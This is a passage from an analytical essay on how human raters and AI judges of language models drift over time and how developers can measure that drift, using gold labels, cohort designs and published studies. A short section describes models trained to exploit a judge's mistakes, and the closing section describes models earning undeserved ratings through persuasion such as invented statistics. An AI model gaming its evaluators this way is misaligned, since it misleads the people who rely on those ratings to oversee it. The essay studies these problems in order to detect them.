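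| Autumn, more lenient | 6 | 30 | 82% | 62% |
| Autumn, less accurate | 18 | 18 | 82% | 50% |

Agreement falls by three points in both autumns, but separate counts of false rejections and false acceptances distinguish them. Lenient raters make fewer false rejections and more false acceptances, while less accurate raters make more of both.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its measure of the first is

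d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of good answers that raters accept, F is the share of bad answers that they accept, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In spring d′ is 2.07. For the lenient raters it is 2.08, so they can tell good from bad as well as ever and have only lowered the bar. For the less accurate raters it is 1.83.

Leniency on this scale is easy to detect, since a jump from 15 to 30 false acceptances is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss of accuracy is much harder to detect, because a developer would need roughly 2,400 gold judgments in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall in agreement.

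The errors can also show how the model has influenced raters. Suppose half of the bad answers are in the model's characteristic style, and these accounted for 7 of the 15 false acceptances in spring. If they account for 22 of the 30 in autumn, the number from the other half is still 8, so raters have become more lenient only toward the model's style. Anchors could show that raters now like this style more, but gold labels are needed to show that they are accepting bad answers because of it.

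A developer can then correct the model's own score. If a fraction q of its answers is really good, raters will accept a share a = qH + (1 − q)F, which rearranges to

q = (a − F) / (H − F).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose raters accepted 60% of version 1's answers in spring and 68% of version 2's in autumn, and became more lenient between the two, as in the table. The corrected rates are (0.60 − 0.15)/0.70, or 64%, and (0.68 − 0.30)/0.64, or 59%. The raw acceptance rate rose by eight points, but the corrected rate fell by five. The correction assumes that raters make errors at the same rates on the model's new answers as on the gold items, and that the gold labels are right.

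### Labelers and raters who know too much

If experts who already use the model make the gold set, they may label some flawed answers good because they have come to like the model's style. A rater who has never used the model and rejects those answers will then appear less accurate than one who has acquired the same taste. As more raters acquire it, agreement with the gold labels rises, and the developer mistakes this drift for improvement.

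Unexposed labelers are getting harder to find. In a survey at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, 22.5% of reviewers barred from using language models said they had used one anyway (cited in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo's 2026 study of AI peer review). Developers should at least record which AI systems each labeler uses.

Raters may also recognize gold items because they have seen them before or because the items look different from the rest of the work. They will then take more care over these items, so their measured accuracy will be higher than their accuracy on ordinary tasks. It helps to replace gold items regularly and to check whether raters spend longer on them than on other items.

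AI judges can recognize items from their training data. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers on which another conference, ICLR, had already decided. It recognized 28 and correctly named the first author of 27. Recognizing a paper doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The older Claude Opus 4.6 said it recognized the paper in 11 reviews and accepted all 11, although ICLR had rejected three of them and the authors had withdrawn a fourth. Judging by its record on similar papers, it would have accepted about five. To keep models from relying on memorized decisions, Guo collected AI ratings of papers whose decisions don't exist yet and registered the analysis in advance. ICLR will announce those decisions on December 16, 2026.

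### Testing too often against the same labels

Even a perfectly labeled gold set becomes less reliable when a developer reuses it to improve an AI judge. Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of the judge's instructions, each of which would judge about 80% of answers correctly in general, and tests them all on the same 200 gold items. By chance alone, the best version will score about 87%. If the developer keeps adjusting that version and retesting it on the same items, its score will keep rising without any real improvement.

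Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* how much consulting held-out data while building a classifier can inflate its score. They generated 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels, then built a classifier from the 500 that looked most useful, consulting the held-out data to choose them. The classifier scored 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

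Their remedy is an algorithm that stands between the developer and the held-out data. When the developer asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, so the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts from the developer's budget. The threshold is also slightly random, to stop the developer from working out the hidden values by asking many similar questions. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new data. In the same experiment, this method correctly reported an accuracy near 50%.

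However, the experiment used 10,000 held-out records. Expert gold sets often have a few hundred, and on a set that small the noise could hide the differences a developer cares about. A simpler version of the idea is to keep two gold sets, using one for everyday work and opening the other only before major decisions. Neither approach helps if the labels are wrong.

### New answers and old labels

Raters who spot every mistake in last year's answers may still miss mistakes in this year's. If the gold set contains short answers with obvious errors, and the new model writes long reports with subtle errors, the values of H and F from the gold set no longer apply and the correction above fails.

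Public tests of AI models have a similar problem, and their makers revise them often. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, cut its knowledge test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or had errors. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

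Adding new gold items in every round keeps the set relevant, but someone has to label them, and by then more experts will have used the model. The developer therefore has to choose between labels that cover the model's new answers and labelers who have never seen its old ones. Outcomes that a computer or a later event can check avoid this conflict, but they aren't available for tone or tact.

### When raters are right to change their minds

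A gold set can also be wrong because its makers hadn't yet understood what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models as they used a tool for designing automatic checks. Most worked on a task in which GPT-3.5 extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes with the tool, in which they chose criteria for a good output and gave outputs a thumbs up or down.

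Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. One participant noticed that some outputs turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name "Nike", and had to decide whether that broke the rule against hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Another didn't believe an output was bad but marked it as bad to be consistent with earlier grades.

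The strongest case for treating some drift as legitimate is that people may discover what they want by looking at outputs, in which case labels they fixed beforehand record a less informed opinion. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the specific outputs they saw. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read students' work.

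Another of their examples is harder to classify. Two participants first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing that the outputs often broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. They may have realized that the original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could do, which would be performative drift. The study had no comparison group that graded another model's outputs, so it can't show which explanation is right.

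A developer doesn't have to settle this before reporting results. Both standards can be written down and applied to both versions of the model, as in this invented example:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule: every name is a proper noun | 60% | 62% |
| New rule: most names are proper nouns | 75% | 78% |

A developer who changed the rule between versions without rescoring the earlier version would compare 60% with 78% and report a gain of 18 points. The table shows that the model improved by two or three points and that the new rule accounts for the rest. Rescoring works for rules that people can state explicitly, but it is less reliable for taste, because raters who have come to like a style may be unable to judge as they did before.

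The table doesn't show which rule is better. One way to investigate is to ask people who have graded other models' outputs but not this one's. They have the experience that helps people work out their criteria, but they haven't adapted to this model's failings.

### Comparing models with fixed human work

GDPval compares a model's work with that of a human professional. OpenAI recruited experts from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their real work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabeled pieces of work. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the first round, OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each task and model.

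The human work in OpenAI's 220-task "gold subset" is, despite the name, an anchor by the definitions used here, because it stays the same while graders give a new verdict every time. As in other side-by-side comparisons, a general rise in standards largely cancels out, but a growing taste for AI-written documents would not. Blinding offers little protection against that. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

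In the first results, from 2025, experts judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

Drift is unlikely to explain most of that rise. Counting ties as wins, the increase from 47.6% to 84.9% is a shift of 1.8 on the Bradley–Terry scale from the previous section. If experts had come to favor AI-written work by 0.4 on that scale, GPT-5.5 would still have scored about 79% without that preference. Drift could more easily explain small differences between models. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is only 0.3, so a modest preference for OpenAI's style could have produced it. To check, OpenAI could ask current graders to re-rank the deliverables from 2025.

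The human work is also becoming too easy to beat. A rate of 85% leaves little room to show further progress, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggested that stronger models could eventually replace the human baseline. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) report GDPval-AA v2, a version by Artificial Analysis in which AI judges compare the models with each other, and include no comparison with human professionals.

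### Judges that don't drift

Grading answers can't shift the preferences of an AI judge with fixed weights, instructions and settings, though its ratings still vary a little at random. When Guo had four models review the same 24 papers again, between one and five papers per model switched between acceptance and rejection. Such a judge is also much cheaper than an expert. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

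A frozen judge can still be biased. The GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. Such a bias would give an unearned advantage to a new version that writes more like the judge than the old one did, though it would cancel out if both versions benefited equally. To reduce this problem, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from a panel of models by three companies.

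Training can also teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Any judge overrates some answers, and a model trained to score well will produce more of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Gao and colleagues showing that optimizing against an imperfect learned reward can make a model worse by the true standard. Developers should therefore measure progress with a judge that doesn't supply the training signal, and keep checking that judge against gold labels.

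Sooner or later the judge also needs replacing, because its maker withdraws it or it is no longer capable enough to grade the work. Replacing it can change the scores sharply. Guo gave successive versions of the same models identical ICLR submissions and instructions, and counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as an acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers went from acceptance to rejection, and none went from rejection to acceptance. On 60 papers, the share accepted fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Anyone who tracked quality by these scores without knowing that the judge had changed would have concluded that research quality had fallen sharply.

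Telling the judges that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help. On a smaller set of papers, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The new judge's critiques were more negative, so it wasn't just applying a higher cutoff to the same assessment. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate both sets. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the acceptance share by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. In a neutral format, the critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. In a check by another AI model, the papers' text supported more than 80% of the points in both sets. The newer version may be a better critic, even though its scores mean something different.

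The papers' ranking changed less than their scores. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance shares differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated more strongly, at about 0.9, though on a smaller sample. Switching to another company's judge may be riskier. Guo cites a preregistered study by Han and Kim in which doing so changed the ranking of the systems under test.

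Not every replacement has such a large effect. In Guo's study, six of eleven steps between consecutive model generations lowered the acceptance share by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that upgrading its graders that August raised scores slightly and left rankings largely the same. An earlier revision of its GDPval test changed the judge, the scale and other settings together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,785 on the original version (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 1,494 on the new one, according to OpenAI's July table. Scores on such a scale are meaningful only relative to other models' scores on the same version, so the 291-point drop doesn't show that GPT-5.5 got worse.

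Outside readers can rarely check for such changes. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that, for 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score.

Guo tried a repair that needs no human labels, in which each version accepts the 30% of papers it ranks highest. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their original ratings. But neither version came detectably closer to the human reviewers' verdicts. A fixed quota also can't measure progress, because 30% of papers would pass even if all of them had improved.

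A developer who wants to measure progress should have the old and new judges score the same gold items before retiring the old judge. Each judge's false acceptances and false rejections then give the values of F and H for the correction formula, which puts both judges' scores on a common scale. The gold labels need to be more reliable than one person's opinion, since Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one human reviewer's rating and the average of the other two across 36,464 ICLR submissions.

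## Comparing raters who have worked with the model with raters who have not

Anchors and gold labels can show that raters have changed, but not whether the model changed them. To test that, a developer can have people who haven't worked with the model rate the same outputs as people who have, in the same weeks and under the same instructions. Neither group sees the model's suggestions while rating. The exposed raters' average minus the unexposed raters' average estimates the effect of working with the model, since subtracting cancels out any drift the two groups share.

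Take the earlier example, in which version 1's users came to like encouraging endings over the summer. The anchors suggested that version 2 was better by 0.2. Unexposed raters would have reached the opposite verdict:

| | Version 1's answers | Version 2's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Unexposed raters | 3.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

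The 0.3 in the corner is the number that matters for choosing between the versions, because it is how much exposure favors version 2 over version 1. If both versions had the same gap, the exposed raters would still compare them correctly. Unlike the correction with anchors, this comparison also doesn't require the developer to guess which style the raters have come to like.

### What else gets into the gap

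The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have given similar ratings had neither worked with the model. This is rarely true when the experienced raters chose to use it. Suppose half of all newcomers like the model's style and rate its answers 4.4, while the other half rate them 3.6, for an average of 4.0. Six months later, 80% of the people who like the style are still using the model, compared with 40% of those who don't. The remaining users give an average rating of 4.13. A developer who compared them with newcomers would attribute the 0.13 difference to exposure, although nobody's opinion had changed.

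If the developer recruits one pool of raters and randomly assigns some of them to work with the model, the two groups should be comparable at the start. Raters can still drop out afterward, and those who dislike the model may leave first. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn of this survivorship bias in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, and of losing track of users' identities. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Novelty and Primacy* that the people with the most days in an experiment are also likely to be the product's most loyal users. The standard remedy is to compare people by the group they started in, whether or not they stayed. To make this possible, the developer invites everyone back for the final rating, including those who quit, and pays them enough to come.

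Familiarity with the task also matters. Glickman and Sharot found that, before any AI was involved, people called 52.2% of arrays of faces sad in their first block of trials and 49.2% in the later ones. After three months of work, raters know the guidelines and have settled on their own way of applying them. A comparison group that did no rating in those months would differ for that reason alone, so it should do the same amount of rating on another model's answers to the same prompts. The gap between the groups then measures the effect of working with this model instead of the other one, and any taste that raters would pick up from either model cancels out.

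Random assignment balances skill and strictness only on average, so small groups can still differ by chance. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a five-point scale, a developer needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2. Collecting more ratings from each person barely helps, because most of the noise comes from differences between people. Having everyone rate a common set of answers before the exposure begins, and then adjusting for those scores, helps more. If raters' early and late averages correlate at 0.7, about 72 people per group are enough. The early scores also show whether the groups started out similar.

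### InstructGPT's held-out labelers

OpenAI made this comparison in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, about 85% of the time. Because the model might only have learned to please those particular people, OpenAI hired more contractors from the same vendors and used none of their work for training. These held-out contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

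The team also tested the reward model by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on the rankings of four, and predicting the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time for the group left out and 72.4% for the labelers the model was trained on. The reward model had learned a few individual quirks, but mostly preferences that applied to other people too.

Both tests checked for overfitting to particular people at one point in time, so neither could have measured drift over rounds of retraining. The test with five groups could even hide drift. All five groups had been rating OpenAI's models, and if that work had given them similar preferences, the similarity would have made the reward model better at predicting the fifth group's choices. The held-out labelers were closer to an unexposed group, but OpenAI hired them separately instead of drawing both groups at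 random from one pool, and they did not have to pass the screening test that the original contractors took. To test for drift, OpenAI would have had to repeat this comparison with newly hired people after each round of retraining and check whether the two groups' verdicts on the same answers differed more over time.

### Same treatment, different histories

Google's search advertising group faced a similar problem. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien asked whether people who keep seeing poor ads gradually stop clicking on ads in general. This is hard to measure by giving one group of users the old system, A, and another the new system, B, and tracking the difference in clicks for several months. A change in the number of ads also affects clicks immediately, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term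 studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, reports that even small variations in the immediate effect can obscure the slow change in users' habits. The team found it practically impossible to adjust for these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

The first solution was to add a post-period, in which both groups get the same system after months on different ones. Any remaining difference in how they click must then come from their different histories. A pre-period, in which both groups also get the same system, checks that they were alike to begin with.

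The drawback is that the result is known only at the end. To follow the change as it happens, Google added another group that gets system B for a single day. Each day, Google randomly picks new members for this group from a large pool of users who otherwise always have system A. On any given day, the long-term B users and the one-day B users see the same system and differ only in what they saw before.

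Sadeghi and colleagues write out the algebra for a version with fixed groups, in which some users start on B and others switch to it later. Suppose the average behavior of people on B in period t is

α + βₜ + τ + δ,

where α is a baseline, βₜ is anything that affects everybody in that period, τ is the immediate effect of B, and δ is what people have learned from B so far. For people who have only just switched, δ is zero. Subtracting their average from that of the long-term group in the same period removes α, βₜ and τ, and leaves δ.

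Sadeghi and colleagues prefer a difference-in-differences, which doesn't need the late switchers. It subtracts the first period's gap between B users and A users, τ, from a later period's gap, τ + δ. This is easier to run and gives more precise estimates, but unlike a comparison with a group that starts late, it works only if the immediate effect τ stays constant. They argue that large seasonal changes in τ are rare at Microsoft, where they tested the method. The assumption looks riskier for ratings of AI, since a competitor's release can suddenly make one model's answers look dated without affecting another's.

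Google used these designs on ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The studies usually took about three months. Partly because of such results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien say the method applies outside advertising. However, clicking on ads is a habit rather than a considered judgment, so Google's learning speeds don't carry over to raters.

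When an exposure effect builds gradually, a short test will underestimate it. If the effect approached its full size exponentially with a time constant of six weeks, raters would show 49% of it after four weeks and 86% after twelve.

### A schedule for raters

The post-period design is easy to adapt to raters. In week 0, everyone rates a common set of answers. For the next twelve weeks, a randomly chosen half of the raters evaluate the model while the others evaluate a different one. In week 13, both halves rate the same new set of answers, without suggestions. To learn whether the gap between the halves closes, the developer can repeat this test with new answers in weeks 17 and 25, keeping everyone away from the model in between. The tests should be short, because reading the model's answers begins to expose the comparison group.

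Google's one-day group needs a large pool. Suppose a company has 600 raters who work on other models, and each day it sends ten of them to join the model's regular team. If it draws at random from the full pool every day, then after 60 days about a quarter of the raters will have joined more than once, and over a third won't have joined at all. Google's pool is so large that this hardly matters, but a rating company should cross raters off the list once they have joined. The visitors also need to know the interface and the guidelines from their usual work, or their first-day confusion will look like a difference in taste.

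A company with fewer raters can stagger their entry. It divides them at random into four cohorts, and every four weeks another cohort moves to the model:

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A | Model | Model | Model | Other work |
| Cohort B | Other work | Model | Model | Model |
| Cohort C | Other work | Other work | Model | Model |
| Cohort D | Other work | Other work | Other work | Model |

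At the end of week 12, all four cohorts rate the same answers. They have worked with the model for twelve, eight, four and zero weeks, so the developer can see whether the gap between exposed and unexposed raters grows with exposure. A gap that appears between zero and four weeks and then stays flat suggests that raters adjust quickly, whereas a gap that keeps growing would mean that the problem gets worse the longer raters work with the model. Cohort A's ratings in week 16 show whether a four-week break reverses the effect.

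The same schedule can also be used to measure shared drift. When Cohort D rates saved answers in weeks 4, 8 and 12, it has not yet worked with the model, so if its ratings fall over that time, the model's direct influence can't be the cause. The ratings could still fall because the raters have had more practice. Comparing the first ratings of people who join at different times rules out practice as a cause too. On Chatbot Arena, people who joined later cast harsher first votes.

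Rotation can limit the exposure effect as well as measure it. With the six-week time constant assumed above, a team whose members each stay for twelve weeks and start at staggered times shows 57% of the full effect on average. With four-week stays, this falls to 27%, but shorter stays require more training and leave the team with less experienced raters. Staggered starts also keep the team's average time with the model the same from round to round. When everyone starts together, average exposure is much higher in the second round than in the first, and the increase is confounded with the difference between the model's two versions.

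### Rating as an influence of its own

Survey researchers have used overlapping cohorts for decades, partly because answering questions can change how people answer them later, an effect called panel conditioning. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for another four. Each month's sample therefore includes eight groups of households, from those in their first interview to those in their eighth. All eight groups should represent the country equally well, but *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2017) reports that the unemployment rate is higher among groups in earlier interviews than among those in later ones, and that the difference has grown over the years.

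Some of that difference may be due to which households keep answering. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (2017), Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche tried to rule this out by accounting for dropout when they compared people at different stages of a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. They found that taking part had changed the answers to at least some questions.

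The repeated tests in the schedule above are therefore a small treatment themselves. By week 12, raters in Cohort D have taken the test twice and may have started to think about tone because they were repeatedly asked about it. The developer can reserve a few raters who take the test only once and compare them with the rest. Panel conditioning is also a reason not to treat a newcomer's opinion as the true one, because people can answer more carefully in a second interview than in the first, or more carelessly if they have learned which answers lead to extra questions.

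### Does the influence outlast the assistance?

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether an AI's influence outlasts its suggestions, using, in effect, a post-period design. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each a grid of dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the others the reverse. A simulated AI displayed a recommendation next to each sample. It was right about every type of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

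In the second of three experiments, 199 people judged 60 samples, with a random half seeing the AI's recommendations. Everyone then judged another 25 without help. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the results were:

| Share of wrong answers | AI group | Group without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the AI group had recommendations | 35% | 6% | 29 points |
| After the AI was gone | 18% | 5% | 13 points |

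About 13 points of the gap, somewhat less than half, remained. In the terms used here, those 13 points are an exposure effect, and most of the other 16 are probably a suggestion effect. The AI's influence also spread to samples it had never judged. Five of the last 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. On average, people from the AI group sorted 2.9 of these five the way the AI would have leaned, compared with 2.2 in the other group.

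In the third experiment, the group that started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical samples with its help and 33% without it, and the drop was not statistically significant. About 81% of the participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so noticing them was not enough to protect participants.

Warnings about AI errors help somewhat. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), Vicente and Matute told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. After the AI was removed, this group had a 7% error rate on the critical samples, compared with 19% for people given no information, although that difference on its own was not statistically significant. In another experiment, people given a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes than people who had worked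 without AI, so a developer can't make exposed raters equivalent to unexposed ones just by warning them.

These tasks have right answers and the AI gives explicit advice. Raters of a chatbot mostly read its output, and one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments comes closer to that. Participants saw photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, and the AI gave no advice. When participants repeated the first task, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. Among people who had looked at abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, with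 a 95% interval from 1 to 13.

So merely looking at a model's output can change later judgments on different material. People also seem to be bad at noticing this influence. In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside algorithms with different faults. They thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Asking raters whether the model has affected them therefore cannot replace a comparison group.

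None of these experiments shows how long the influence lasts. The tests without AI were part of the same experiment as the exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say the persistence of the influence still needs study. An influence that fades overnight would matter little for a rater who comes back to the model's answers after a month, but it could still affect someone who reads them every working day.

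### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence from regular work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the centers introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

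The study was observational and had no doctors who stayed unexposed over the same months, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed that winter. Patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how often they were sedated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks some confounding probably remained. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the decline.

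Even if the AI did cause it, the reason may not be lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs proper trials.

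Mori was also part of the team behind a Norwegian trial that appeared in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

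| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of finding a polyp after AI versus before is 0.76 to 1.12. The low end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

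Another problem with the Norwegian design is that all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced ones were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first. If they were still gaining skill, ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Staggered entry would have solved this problem. If some doctors had started using AI a year later than others, the team could have compared the two groups in the same months. By October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI.

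Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results could both hold if the effect is strong while doctors are using AI and fades after they stop. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

If that also holds for people who rate AI, the right time for the test depends on its purpose. To measure how much exposure distorts the ratings it is collecting now, a developer should run the test during the raters' normal working weeks, because a test after a break would understate the distortion. The test should come after the break if the developer hopes to use former raters as an unexposed group again. Even a null result would have to be precise, since the Norwegian trial shows that an imprecise one can miss a substantial effect.

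### When the exposed raters are right

A gap between the groups shows that working with the model changed people's judgment, but not that the change was for the worse. In Glickman and Sharot's dot task, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. They gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they hadn't copied it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later, independent colonoscopy work, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

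Something similar could happen to raters. A person who has read thousands of a model's answers may know that it tends to invent sources when it sounds most certain. That person will correctly rate such answers lower than a newcomer would. In that case, replacing experienced raters with unexposed ones would make the ratings worse and reward the model for sounding certain. Some outputs also mislead people who are seeing them for the first time.

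Gold labels, where they exist, can show whether working with the model has made raters better or worse at spotting mistakes. If experienced raters accept fewer bad answers than newcomers do, and just as many good ones, they have learned to spot mistakes. If they accept more bad answers, and the extra ones are all in the model's usual style, working with the model has taught them to overlook mistakes. Tone and tact often have no gold label that both groups would accept as fair. The developer can then report how much exposure changes the verdict, but has to decide on other grounds whether to build the product for current users or future ones.

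### Nobody is new to AI

The comparison also assumes that the unexposed raters have not used the model, but if the assistant is popular, some of them will be using it at home. If everyone in the exposed group has worked with the model and 30% of the comparison group has too, the measured gap will be only 70% of the effect. A developer can correct for this by dividing the gap by the difference in exposure, so a gap of 0.28 becomes 0.28 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.4. This works only if people report their use honestly and if private use changes them as much as paid rating does.

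Exposure to other AI is harder to deal with, because anyone a developer recruits today has probably read a lot of AI-written text. Suppose that working with an assistant would raise the rating a person with no experience of AI gives its style by 0.4 points, but that other assistants with a similar style have already raised everyone's ratings by 0.3. The gap between exposed and unexposed raters is then only 0.1. The other 0.3 is still in the unexposed raters' scores, and the comparison treats it as shared drift.

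That is correct if the other assistants developed the style independently. But if their makers copied it from this model, for instance by training on its answers, the model has changed people who never used it, and part of its performative drift looks like shared drift. Random assignment within a single company can't separate the two kinds of drift, because the model has influenced both groups.

Old ratings can partly make up for this. A developer can't recruit people from before ChatGPT, but some ratings from that time still exist, along with the answers that were rated. If people who have never worked with the model rate the same answers today, the difference between the old and new ratings gives an idea of how far general standards have moved because of AI and everything else that has happened since.

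## Persuasion that works on a rater's first contact with a model

Comparing exposed with unexposed raters shows whether working with a model has changed people's judgment. But a model's answers can also get undeserved approval from people whose judgment hasn't changed. If most readers trust an answer more when it cites a statistic, training on their ratings will produce more statistics, including invented ones. Someone who has never seen the model may trust these statistics as readily as a rater with three months' experience.

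Suppose an unexposed rater scores an answer q + p, where q is the score the answer deserves and p is the extra credit it gets for being convincing. An exposed rater gives q + p + e, where e is the exposure effect. Subtracting one from the other leaves e, and p cancels no matter how large it is. In this invented example, version 2 is worse than version 1 but more convincing, and exposure has no effect:

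| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Unexposed raters | 3.9 | 4.2 | +0.3 |
| Exposed raters | 3.9 | 4.2 | +0.3 |

If persuasion works on a rater's first contact with a model, unexposed evaluators and exposed raters give the same wrong ratings, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the problem. Anchor items would not reveal it either, because their scores change only when raters change.

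How much of a rating gain is real depends on what training has to work with. If q and p vary independently across the answers a model could give, and both follow a normal distribution, then choosing answers with higher ratings raises true quality by only a fraction

var(q) / (var(q) + var(p))

of the rise in ratings. If both vary equally, half of the gain is real. If the model has no way of finding better answers, only p can rise, and the whole gain is persuasion.

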